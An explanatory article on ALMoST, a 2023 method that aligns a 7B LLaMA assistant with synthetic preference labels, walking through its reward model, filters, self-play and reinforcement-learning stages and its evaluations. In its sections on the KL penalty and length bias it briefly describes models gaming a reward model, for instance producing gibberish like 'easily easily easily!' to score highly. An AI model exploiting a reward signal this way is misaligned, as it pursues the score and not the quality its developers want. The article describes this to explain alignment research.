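# ALMoST: Aligning Language Models with Synthetic Feedback

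## The human data that ALMoST tried to replace

ALMoST (Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset) is a method for turning a language model into an assistant without asking people to compare its answers. The 7-billion-parameter model it produced has the same name. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) introduced both. Its seven authors came from NAVER, a South Korean internet company, and two universities, KAIST and Seoul National University. They posted the paper on 23 May 2023, revised it on 21 October, and published it that December at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference held in Singapore.

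ALMoST starts with base models, which have only been trained to predict text. First, base models of different sizes answer the same queries, some with many sample answers in their prompt and some with few. ALMoST assumes that larger models with more sample answers write better answers, and it uses the resulting rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score for quality. Next, the reward model selects the best replies in simulated conversations between a user and an assistant, and a base model is trained to reproduce them. Finally, reinforcement learning trains this new assistant to write answers that the reward model scores more highly.

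### RLHF and its cost

ALMoST is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard sequence of steps for RLHF. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, a family of base models with up to 175 billion parameters.

Their sequence begins with demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. Contractors wrote them, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model then wrote several answers to each of a new set of prompts, and contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into comparisons: two answers to one query, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The reward model learned from these comparisons by minimising, on average over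 all pairs, the quantity

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the query, r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that the chosen answer is better. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula works the same way no matter who or what supplied the labels, and ALMoST depends on this.

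In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward for each answer was the reward model's score minus a penalty that grew as the model's behaviour moved away from the SFT model's. Without a penalty like this, a model can learn to give answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like.

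All this took a lot of human work. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The demonstration data covered about 13,000 training prompts and the ranking data about 33,000. Kim and colleagues cite the second figure as 33,000 comparisons, but it counts prompts. Contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. Another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage needed no labels, but they came from OpenAI's own customers, a source that outside groups did not have.

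The human data was worth the expense. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The labels behind this result were noisy, though. Two contractors who looked at the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted preferences with 72% accuracy for the contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 70% for other contractors. So a substitute for human comparisons could be useful even if it was far from perfect.

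ALMoST also changes the order of the stages. In InstructGPT, the SFT model had to come first because it wrote most of the answers that contractors ranked, and because the reward model started as a copy of it with the last layer removed. ALMoST compares answers from base models, so Kim and colleagues could build the reward model first and use it to choose the data for supervised fine-tuning. One set of comparisons therefore replaces both the human rankings and the human demonstrations.

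### Ways round the cost in spring 2023

By the time ALMoST appeared, several groups had found cheaper ways to make an assistant. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of base models that outside researchers could train further, but the researchers lacked data.

The quickest way to get data was to take it from a model that had already been through RLHF. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people and had it generate 52,000 more in the same style. The data cost less than $500, and training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used questions from people and answers from ChatGPT. It also trained LLaMA, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared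 on a public website, at a cost of around $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

Both projects still relied on human feedback, which OpenAI had paid for and used to train the models whose outputs they copied. OpenAI's terms of use also forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. This restriction affected Databricks, a data and software company, which had trained the first version of its model Dolly on Alpaca's data. Customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and "The answer was unfortunately 'no,'" Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023).

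Databricks returned to human-written data, collecting about 15,000 instructions and answers through a contest among its 5,000 employees. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* describes the resulting model, which is openly licensed and built on Pythia-12B, a base model with 12 billion parameters. Dolly v2 did not rely on OpenAI's models, but the employees wrote only demonstrations, so the data had no comparisons for training a reward model.

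*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a volunteer project that gathered 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 people, who also gave 461,292 quality ratings and ranked alternative replies to the same message. Volunteers wrote nearly all the messages, and 8,576 were synthetic. This was the closest public equivalent of InstructGPT's data, and it shows how much labour such data takes even when nobody is paid. The data was skewed towards a small number of very active users, who wrote a large share of the messages, and the contributors who answered a survey were mostly men.

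Other researchers tried to generate the data with a base model. The best-known example is *Self-Instruct*, the method that Alpaca adapted. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* describes how people wrote 175 seed tasks and base GPT-3 produced more instructions and answers in the same pattern, which were then used to train it. The method needed very little human writing and no aligned model, although GPT-3 was still proprietary. Kilcher and colleagues thought synthetic instruction sets of this kind were not complex or creative enough because they relied on a fixed list of instruction types.

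Context distillation needs even less writing. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in front of whatever a user typed. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate, and a base model tends to carry on in the same manner. The text is known as the HHH prompt, for helpful, honest and harmless. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, without tuning it for any test. Because the prompt takes up room and computing time at every use, the team trained a copy of the model to give the same predictions without the prompt that the original gave with it. Human raters slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it over the distilled one about 53% of the time.

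A last group of methods relied on written principles. In Constitutional AI, another Anthropic method, a model applies a list of principles that people wrote. Dromedary, a model from spring 2023, used 16 principles, five worked examples and 195 seed prompts. According to Kim and colleagues, people produced all of these. A base model received the principles and examples in its prompt and wrote answers that followed them, and those answers became training data.

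Most of these shortcuts replaced the demonstrations. Self-Instruct, context distillation and Dromedary all end by training a model to imitate good answers, which is only the first stage of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on comparisons clearly improved models beyond supervised fine-tuning. Askell and colleagues found that when answers can be ranked from worse to better, models trained on ranked pairs were much better at telling good answers from bad than models trained only to imitate good ones. In open projects, though, comparisons still came from people, as in OpenAssistant, or from a model acting as judge.

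### Labels from a judge and labels from the generator

Preference labels that come from models instead of people are called AI feedback. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes and Madaan, 2023) describes the field as one in which language models make judgments based on a set of principles. The judging model receives a query and two answers and returns a verdict. The Vicuna team evaluated its chatbot this way, putting two models' answers to a question into one prompt and having GPT-4 score each out of ten and explain the scores. The team used the scores only to compare finished models, but such verdicts can also serve as training labels.

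ALMoST gets its labels without needing a person or model to read the answers. It ranks generators in advance, where a generator is a model of a given size with a given prompt. When two generators answer the same query, ALMoST labels the higher-ranked generator's answer as chosen. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of alignment methods, gives the rule as "Large LLMs with more and better shots might give better response overall", where "shots" are demonstrations in the prompt. The survey groups ALMoST with methods that use a model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. This is a little misleading, because ALMoST's labels don't depend on that ability.

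A judge can notice when a strong model has written nonsense, which a label based only on which model wrote the response cannot reflect. But the judge has to be competent, and LMSYS reported that even GPT-4, one of the most capable models of its day, was not very good at judging answers to coding and mathematics questions. GPT-4 was also proprietary and already aligned, so anyone who used it as a judge in 2023 was still relying on OpenAI's human feedback. ALMoST's labels require only base models and an assumption about which of them writes better.

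### Where the belief about size and prompts came from

The belief is based largely on head-to-head tests that Askell and colleagues ran with the HHH prompt. Crowd workers in the United States talked with two models at once and, after each message, chose the answer that seemed more helpful and honest. The models had roughly 200 million, 800 million, 3 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, and the researchers collected about 6,000 comparisons. They summarized the results as Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time.

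The score rose linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, and did not think the two largest models were equally good. They may well be right, but the human preferences don't directly show that the largest model was better.

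A regular trend in the averages also allows many exceptions. If a larger model leads a smaller one by 100 points and someone always labels the larger model's answer as better, raters would disagree with 36 of every 100 labels. They would disagree with fewer if the gap between the models were larger.

The advantage of size also depends on the prompt. When the researchers measured toxic language, larger unprompted models produced more of it. The HHH prompt reduced it, and on toxic inputs it helped larger models more. This partly reconciles the ranking rule with InstructGPT, where a trained assistant with 1.3 billion parameters beat a base model with 175 billion. ALMoST compares base models with one another, and gives all of them a prompt that shows how an assistant behaves.

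The evidence on the number of demonstrations is much weaker. Askell and colleagues tried a short prompt with one conversation instead of 14, and wrote that it "seems to hurt performance". They tested this only at 13 and 52 billion parameters, and raters only slightly preferred the full prompt. Their programming tests suggest that a long prompt can even make small models perform worse. With the HHH prompt, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code, but the smaller models wrote worse code, which the researchers explained by saying the prompt confused them.

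The ranking rule also assumes that better demonstrations give better answers. The head-to-head tests don't check this, because they never compare two prompts of equal length and different quality. The closest result concerns TruthfulQA, a test built from questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt made of sample questions and answers from TruthfulQA itself raised scores on the test far more than the HHH prompt did. This shows that the choice of demonstrations matters, but examples drawn from the test are a special case and give only weak evidence about which of two general-purpose prompts will produce the better assistant.

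## Building a reward model from assumed rankings

Starting from ten queries, ALMoST first builds a set of 13,687 comparisons and trains a reward model on them. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model generates more queries, and LLaMA models of three sizes answer them. The reward model also starts as a LLaMA base model, with 7 billion parameters.

### Queries, generators and the ranking rule

The queries come from a variant of Self-Instruct. Kim and colleagues put ten seed queries in a prompt and had LLaMA-30B continue the list until they had about 10,000. To keep the list varied, they removed queries too similar to others by Rouge-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.

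Five generators then answered each query. From best to worst, ALMoST ranks them as follows:

1. LLaMA-30B with three demonstrations from the Faithful prompt
2. LLaMA-30B with five demonstrations from the HHH prompt
3. LLaMA-13B with three demonstrations from the HHH prompt
4. LLaMA-7B with three demonstrations from the HHH prompt
5. LLaMA-7B with one demonstration from the HHH prompt

The researchers made the Faithful prompt by rewriting three HHH conversations with longer and more structured answers. It opens by describing an assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and that doesn't let caution get in the way of being useful. In one conversation, the user asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti. The assistant says yes and gives a numbered list of reasons, starting with flavour.

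The ranking rule does not determine an order when model size, the number of demonstrations and their quality conflict. This happens with the top two generators, which are both 30B models, because one has better demonstrations and the other has more. Kim and colleagues rank the one with better demonstrations first. The rest of the order follows from the rule. The second generator is larger than the third and has more demonstrations, the third is larger than the fourth, and the fourth has more demonstrations than the fifth.

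Five answers per query make ten pairs, so 10,000 queries could yield up to 100,000 comparisons. Fewer than one in seven of those passed Kim and colleagues' two filters.

### The loss, and why wrong labels matter

ALMoST trains its reward model on the comparisons with the same loss as InstructGPT. For one comparison, the loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

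If the gap is +1, the reward model's ranking matches the label and the loss is 0.31. If the gap is −1, the ranking contradicts the label and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss also rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so a comparison where the model contradicts the label has about 2.7 times as much effect on the scores, which helps only when the label is right.

Some wrong labels do little damage. Suppose that 64% of the labels for one kind of pair are correct and the errors are random. The average loss is then lowest at a reward gap of log(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, which still ranks the better answer first. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. If large models sometimes stop after a few words, and ALMoST labels those fragments as chosen, the reward model can learn to give fragments high scores.

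The released code makes one pass over the data, with 128 comparisons per update, or about 107 updates for 13,687 comparisons.

### The heuristic filter

The heuristic filter looks for answers that are likely to be failures. It drops any answer with a phrase such as "I don't know", however large the model that wrote it. It then applies a test of length to each remaining pair, and keeps the pair if the chosen answer is

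- longer than the rejected answer, or
- longer than M − S/2, where M is the mean length of the answers to that query in characters, and S is their standard deviation.

Take an invented query whose five answers, in rank order, have 900, 70, 20, 260 and 300 characters. The second answer begins "I don't know". The mean of the five lengths is 310 and the standard deviation is about 314, so the threshold is 310 − 157 = 153. Dropping the second answer leaves four answers and six pairs:

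| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 900 characters | 20 characters | Kept: chosen answer is longer |
| 900 characters | 260 characters | Kept: chosen answer is longer |
| 900 characters | 300 characters | Kept: chosen answer is longer |
| 20 characters | 260 characters | Dropped |
| 20 characters | 300 characters | Dropped |
| 260 characters | 300 characters | Kept: chosen answer is above 153 |

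The two dropped pairs would have trained the reward model to prefer a 20-character answer from a 13B model to fuller answers from a 7B model. Kim and colleagues give a real example in their appendix, where the filter removes a pair that ranked a 13B answer above a 7B one.

The last row shows why the filter has a threshold, which lets some shorter answers be chosen. If the chosen answer always had to be longer, a reward model trained on the filtered data might learn only to score answers by their character count.

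Even so, the filter favours pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. Its length test can remove a pair only if the chosen answer is no longer than the rejected one. In the example, the chosen answer was longer in three of six pairs before the length test and in three of four after it. Kim and colleagues write that the filter prevents length bias, which is fair compared with the simpler filter, but compared with no filter, it makes length a better predictor of the label.

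### The As-is filter

The second filter is itself a reward model, which Kim and colleagues call the As-is RM. They trained it on pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers, and kept a synthetic comparison only if this model also preferred the chosen answer. According to its data card, Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains pairs in which users rated one answer above the other, with at most ten pairs per question.

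Askell and colleagues had already trained reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits before training them on purpose-made human comparisons. They found that the models then needed fewer of those comparisons. ALMoST instead uses StackExchange votes to check labels that come from another source.

This filter uses a judge model, trained on human votes, that evaluates the answers themselves. The judge can discard a comparison labeled by the ranking rule but can't reverse the label, so every remaining comparison still follows the assumed order.

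This judge probably gives long answers higher scores too. In *A Long Way to Go*, a study of answer length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer had won in 59.6% of StackExchange pairs. A 7B reward model they trained on 100,000 such pairs predicted the votes with 70% accuracy, and its scores for eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.55 with length. When they rebalanced the pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation almost disappeared and accuracy fell to 61.9%. StackExchange votes therefore carry some information besides length, but a reward model trained on them without rebalancing relies heavily on length. The As-is filter may well add to the bias toward long answers that the heuristic filter has already introduced.

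### How well the assumed order holds

Kim and colleagues tested the ranking rule by comparing each generator with Alpaca-7B, the assistant trained on text-davinci-003's outputs. GPT-4 judged the answers to the questions that the Vicuna team had written for its own evaluation. They tested the five generators and three others, with 160 judgements for each:

| Generator | Rank in ALMoST | Wins | Ties | Losses |
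|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, Faithful, 3 demonstrations | 1 | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 13B, Faithful, 3 demonstrations | not used | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 7B, Faithful, 3 demonstrations | not used | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 30B, HHH, 5 demonstrations | 2 | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 13B, HHH, 3 demonstrations | 3 | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 7B, HHH, 5 demonstrations | not used | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 7B, HHH, 3 demonstrations | 4 | 12 | 14 | 134 |
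| 7B, HHH, 1 demonstration | 5 | 12 | 15 | 133 |

The five generators fall in the assumed order, though the last two are tied on wins. The results differ greatly between the three parts of the rule.

Wins rise with model size, from 52 at 7B to 59 at 13B and 77 at 30B, when all models use the Faithful prompt and three demonstrations. The HHH results also rise with size, but there the 30B model had five demonstrations and the smaller ones had three, so those results are weaker evidence for the effect of size.

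The number of demonstrations hardly matters. At 7B, using one, three and five demonstrations gives 12, 12 and 15 wins. Kim and colleagues call this a relatively small improvement, but with 160 judgements, a difference of three wins could easily be due to chance.

Demonstration quality matters most. Switching from the HHH prompt to the Faithful prompt adds about 40 wins at every size, even at 30B, where the Faithful prompt has fewer demonstrations. The 7B model with the Faithful prompt beats Alpaca 52 times and the 30B model with the HHH prompt only 39 times, so ranking these two by size would put them in the wrong order.

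Using GPT-4 as the judge may exaggerate the effect of the Faithful prompt. The prompt calls for longer and more structured answers, and a model acting as judge may score longer answers higher regardless of quality. Singhal and colleagues give the same warning about their own evaluation, which also used OpenAI models as judges. The test can't show how much of the effect comes from better content and how much from a format that GPT-4 rates highly.

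The labels are weakest for pairs drawn from the three lowest-ranked generators, which won 17, 12 and 12 times. These make up three of the ten possible pairs. If the three generators are about equally good, the labels on these pairs are close to random, and any useful signal must come from the filters. But the test doesn't distinguish weak generators very well, because all three lose to Alpaca about 80% of the time. Comparing them directly might show a clearer difference.

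### Accuracy on human comparisons

A good order among generators doesn't guarantee a good reward model, so Kim and colleagues also tested the reward model on comparisons made by people. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its "Helpful-base" part has about 44,000 comparisons from crowd workers, who chatted with an Anthropic model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn.

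Helpful-base is a demanding test for ALMoST because nearly all of its replies came from one 52-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had trained by context distillation to behave as if it had the HHH prompt. ALMoST's training examples always pair replies from two different generators. A reward model that had only learned to recognise the style of a 30B model would have little basis for choosing between two replies from the same model.

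Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that the crowd worker chose:

| Method or training data | Training comparisons | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 50.0 |
| Synthetic, heuristic filter removed | not given | 55.5 |
| Always choose the longer answer | none | 59.4 |
| Synthetic, As-is filter removed | not given | 63.3 |
| StackExchange | 25,057 | 63.7 |
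| Synthetic, both filters | 13,687 | 65.2 |
| Helpful-base, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2 |
| Helpful-base, all | 43,835 | 71.8 |

The best result for ALMoST is the tie at 65.2%, where its synthetic comparisons were as useful as nearly 12,000 human ones, even though the human ones came from the same crowd workers as the test. Both sets contain only single exchanges, so neither had an advantage on the longer conversations in the test.

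Kim and colleagues also point out that 65.2% is 90% of the accuracy that the full human data gives. This makes the gap look smaller than it is, because always choosing the longer answer would get 83% by the same measure. The synthetic data gets a little under half of the way from the 59.4% that length alone achieves to the 71.8% that the full human data gives.

No reward model could get close to 100% on Helpful-base. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. They also didn't expect the workers to check facts, and noticed that workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. A higher score means the model better predicts which answers these workers preferred, and those aren't always the more accurate ones.

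The ranking rule looks weaker without the filters. Removing the heuristic filter lowers the reward model's accuracy to 55.5%, which is worse than always picking the longer answer. The likely cause is that a higher-ranked generator sometimes produces a stub or gives up, and ALMoST labels the result as chosen when the filter isn't there to remove it. A lack of data can't explain the drop, since removing a filter leaves more comparisons to train on.

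It is unclear whether the 55.5% comes from removing the heuristic filter alone or from removing both filters. The table lists the two removals one below the other, and the text mentions only a drop of about 10 points, which fits either reading. If the removals are cumulative, 55.5% is the accuracy of the ranking rule with no filters. If they are separate, the As-is filter was still in use and did not make up for the missing length check, and the ranking rule alone would probably do no better. On both readings, the heuristic filter, which is a few lines of code, affects accuracy far more than the As-is filter.

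The comparison with StackExchange is also close. A reward model trained only on StackExchange votes gets 63.7%, and the full ALMoST procedure, which uses those votes as a filter, gets 65.2%. This 1.5-point gain is suggestive at best. Bai and colleagues' standard split sets aside 5% of the data for testing, which would be about 2,200 of these comparisons, and chance alone typically moves accuracy on a test of that size by about a point. Without the As-is filter, the synthetic data gets 63.3%, slightly less than the votes alone.

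The synthetic comparisons contain some information beyond length. The reward model trained on them, without any human votes, scored 63.3%, nearly four points above the rule of picking the longer answer. But publicly available human votes were about as good for training this reward model.

### How much human input remains

Kim and colleagues count 18 human-written items in ALMoST, ten seed queries and eight demonstrations, compared with about 200 for Dromedary. The eight demonstrations match the five HHH conversations and three Faithful ones that the generators needed.

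The count doesn't include the StackExchange votes. The paper's StackExchange reward model learned from 25,057 pairs, nearly twice the number of synthetic comparisons in ALMoST's final set. People wrote the answers in those pairs and voted on them. Nobody had to pay for this data or collect it specially, so the claim that ALMoST is cheap still holds, but its feedback is only partly synthetic. A version with no human votes is possible, though its accuracy on Helpful-base is 1.9 points lower.

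The method also depends on the researchers' own judgement, to a degree that is hard to measure. They decided that the Faithful prompt was better than the HHH prompt, that the quality of demonstrations mattered more than their number, and which phrases and lengths signalled a bad answer. The two choices with the largest measured effects, the Faithful prompt and the heuristic filter, both reflect the researchers' view that a good answer is full and well organised.

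The released code differs somewhat from the procedure in the paper. It supplies 100 seed prompts instead of ten, and its examples use the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA. Its instructions for building comparisons mention the heuristic filter but not the As-is filter. Users enter the ranking themselves by listing their generators from best to worst in a setting called "rubric".

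## Training the assistant and measuring the result

ALMoST uses the finished reward model first to select training conversations and then to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Both uses require comparing answers from a single model, as the Helpful-base test did. The reward model's 65.2% accuracy on that test suggests that it can make these comparisons, but with many mistakes.

### Self-play guided by the reward model

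Kim and colleagues call the selection step reward-model-guided self-play (RMSP). LLaMA-30B generates both sides of a conversation, using the Faithful prompt for the assistant and an adapted version of the HHH prompt for the user. Each conversation opens with one of the queries from the first stage. The assistant samples four replies, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring reply becomes part of the conversation. The user then responds, and the conversation continues this way up to a set limit.

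A language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt gives different replies. RMSP keeps whichever of four replies the reward model scores highest, which is a fairly mild form of selection. That reply has only a 1 in 16 chance of scoring in the lower half of what LLaMA-30B would normally write. RMSP therefore removes most of the low-scoring replies, but it can't produce a reply that LLaMA-30B couldn't have written without it.

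Kim and colleagues used the resulting set of about 20,000 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B. The released code makes three passes over the data in roughly 940 updates of 64 examples each, and cuts each example off at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). It runs on four A100 graphics processors, so a university group could run this stage. The trained model behaves like an assistant without sample conversations in its prompt.

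To find out how much the reward model contributed, Kim and colleagues also trained the 7B model on self-play without it, and on self-play with the HHH prompt in place of the Faithful one. They measured how often each version beat Alpaca with GPT-4 as judge. Two of the untrained generators, which took the same test, help to put the results in context:

| Model | Wins against Alpaca (%) |
|---|---|
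| LLaMA-7B with the Faithful prompt, no training | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-30B with the Faithful prompt, no training | 48.1 |
| LLaMA-7B trained on self-play with the HHH prompt | 15.0 |
| LLaMA-7B trained on self-play without the reward model | 40.0 |
| LLaMA-7B trained on RMSP conversations | 54.3 |

Trained without the reward model, the 7B model does better than it did with a prompt alone but worse than the prompted 30B model it imitates. With the reward model, it wins more often than the 30B model did, because it learns from the best of four replies, while the prompted 30B model gave its first reply.

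Going back to the HHH prompt lowers the win rate more than removing the reward model does, which fits the earlier finding that demonstration quality had the largest effect on the generators. Part of the 14-point gain from the reward model may come from longer replies. The reward model's training data favoured longer answers, so it probably picked the longer replies more often than not, and GPT-4 may have rated the student's replies higher for being long.

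### Reinforcement learning from synthetic feedback

The last stage is reinforcement learning from synthetic feedback (RLSF). The SFT model answers a query, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO adjusts the SFT model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training aims to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here x is the query, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes that answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the original SFT model would write it. The average of the logarithm over answers from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that model has drifted from the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this drift.

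*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 OpenAI study, gives two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), models learned to continue a passage of text so that a sentiment model would score the continuation highly. Without the penalty, they reached very high scores with gibberish such as "easily easily easily!", and a bonus for more varied output did not help.

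The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually comes once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied to each token. The model therefore gets immediate feedback about unusual wording, but no direct indication of which parts of a long answer earned a good score.

Kim and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose training has made the model 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.15 points. Under the formula used to train the reward model, a lead of 0.15 points corresponds to a 54% chance that an answer is better. A small gain in reward can therefore offset the penalty for a large change in behaviour. If the reward model is wrong in some consistent way, a penalty of this size means the assistant will still learn the mistake, but more slowly.

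Training ran for 80,000 episodes, each with one query and one reply of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 English words). That cap is short for an assistant whose sample conversations contain numbered lists of reasons. It may also have helped, because the model could not get extra reward by writing ever longer replies. Other groups would have trouble checking this because the project's repository has code for the reward model and supervised fine-tuning but lists the reinforcement learning code as "TBA".

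### Two multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues first tested the models on two benchmarks that don't require them to write anything. The HHH test, which Askell and colleagues built, has 221 items, each with a query and two possible answers. A model gets an item right if it gives the better answer a higher probability. TruthfulQA works in a similar way, with several answers to each question, of which one is true. The reward model can take both tests too, by scoring the answers:

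| Model | HHH test (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 62.9 | 19.5 |
| ALMoST after SFT | 67.8 | 31.5 |
| ALMoST after RLSF | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 74.7 | 52.5 |
| ALMoST's reward model | 76.0 | 54.8 |

ALMoST scores higher than Alpaca and lower than Vicuna on both tests. Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained on outputs from OpenAI models, so imitating a stronger model doesn't guarantee a better score.

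Reinforcement learning barely changed the HHH score, which rose from 67.8% to 68.8%, or about two items out of 221. On the 61 honesty items, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 62.3%, which is also two items, so the other categories together gained about four. These differences are too small to show that RLSF made the model more aligned or less honest.

The TruthfulQA score rises by 6.5 points, or about 53 of the test's 817 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Bai and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback also raised TruthfulQA scores in their larger models, and that the gain increased with model size. A synthetic reward can apparently have the same effect on a 7B model.

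Kim and colleagues' own results on the HHH test include three ties between ALMoST and its open rivals, so they overstate its lead when they describe it as more accurate in every category. After RLSF, ALMoST has the same honesty score as Alpaca (62.3%). After SFT, it has the same scores as OpenAssistant's model on harmlessness (56.9%) and on the items labelled "other" (69.8%).

The reward model scores highest, beating even Vicuna. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained on human comparisons did much better on the HHH test than ordinary language models. The test involves picking the better of two answers, which is exactly what a reward model learns to do. The assistant learns to write answers, and the probabilities it gives to answers that someone else wrote reflect only some of the reward model's ability to tell good from bad.

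For the same reason, a low score on these tests doesn't always mean a bad assistant. *MAPES* (2026), a study of training models on several values at once, reports HHH and TruthfulQA scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Before any further training, Qwen got 49.2% on the honesty items, 39.0% on the helpfulness items and 33.7% on TruthfulQA. ALMoST scored higher on honesty and TruthfulQA, though Qwen is a far more capable assistant. The two teams may have scored the tests differently, but the comparison is a reason to give more weight to tests in which the models write their own answers.

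### Human raters and GPT-4

In the human evaluation, three raters compared answers to the 80 questions from the Vicuna team's evaluation. Each test paired the RLSF-trained ALMoST with one other model.

Human evaluators preferred ALMoST to Alpaca 55.0% of the time. Against Dolly-v2, the abstract of *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* gives 58.5% and the body text 58.8%. The second figure is probably right, because 47 of 80 questions is 58.75%. The win over Alpaca is more impressive, because Alpaca had the same base model and learned from a model already trained with RLHF.

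Vicuna was clearly better. ALMoST won 25% of the questions and tied on another 25%, so Vicuna won half, twice as many as ALMoST.

The raters also compared ALMoST with its own SFT version, which is the most direct test of whether reinforcement learning helped. The final model won 30 questions (37.5%), tied on 29 (36.3%) and lost 21 (26.3%). If the two versions were equally good, the 51 questions that weren't ties would still split at least this unevenly about one time in four. RLSF probably did improve the answers, since the final model also scored higher on TruthfulQA, but the human evaluation is too small to establish this.

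The raters' overall kappa was 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is at the bottom of the range that researchers usually call moderate. Disagreement between raters tends to hide real differences between models, so it doesn't by itself count against ALMoST.

A more serious limit is that the evaluation barely tested harmlessness. The last question on the raters' form asked which answer was "more helpful and honest", with no mention of harm. The Vicuna team wrote its questions to compare general-purpose chatbots, and few of them would lead a model to give a dangerous or offensive reply. The only direct evidence on harmlessness comes from the few dozen items that cover it in the HHH test.

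GPT-4 also preferred ALMoST to Alpaca. It chose the SFT version of ALMoST 54.3% of the time, while the human raters chose the final version 55.0% of the time. The two figures are for different versions of the model, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, the human preference makes it less likely that the win over Alpaca was only a quirk of GPT-4's judgement. It doesn't rule out an effect of answer length, because people often favour longer answers too, as the crowd workers behind Helpful-base did.

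### The cost in general ability

Training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at other things, a loss known as the alignment tax. Kim and colleagues looked for it with two standard tests. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics, so guessing gets 25%. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | MMLU (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
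|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | 31.3 | 72.1 |
| ALMoST after SFT | 31.5 | 68.0 |
| ALMoST after RLSF | 28.9 | 65.4 |
| Alpaca-7B | 40.3 | 64.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning left the MMLU score unchanged, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 2.6 points. This cut the model's advantage over guessing by about 40%, from 6.5 points to 3.9. Both stages lowered the LAMBADA score.

One possible cause is that RLSF has no mechanism to preserve this kind of knowledge. The KL penalty only discourages changes in how the model answers the training queries, which don't look like exam questions. OpenAI mixed some of the original text-prediction training into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage to limit such losses, as Bai and colleagues point out, but ALMoST's objective doesn't include this training.

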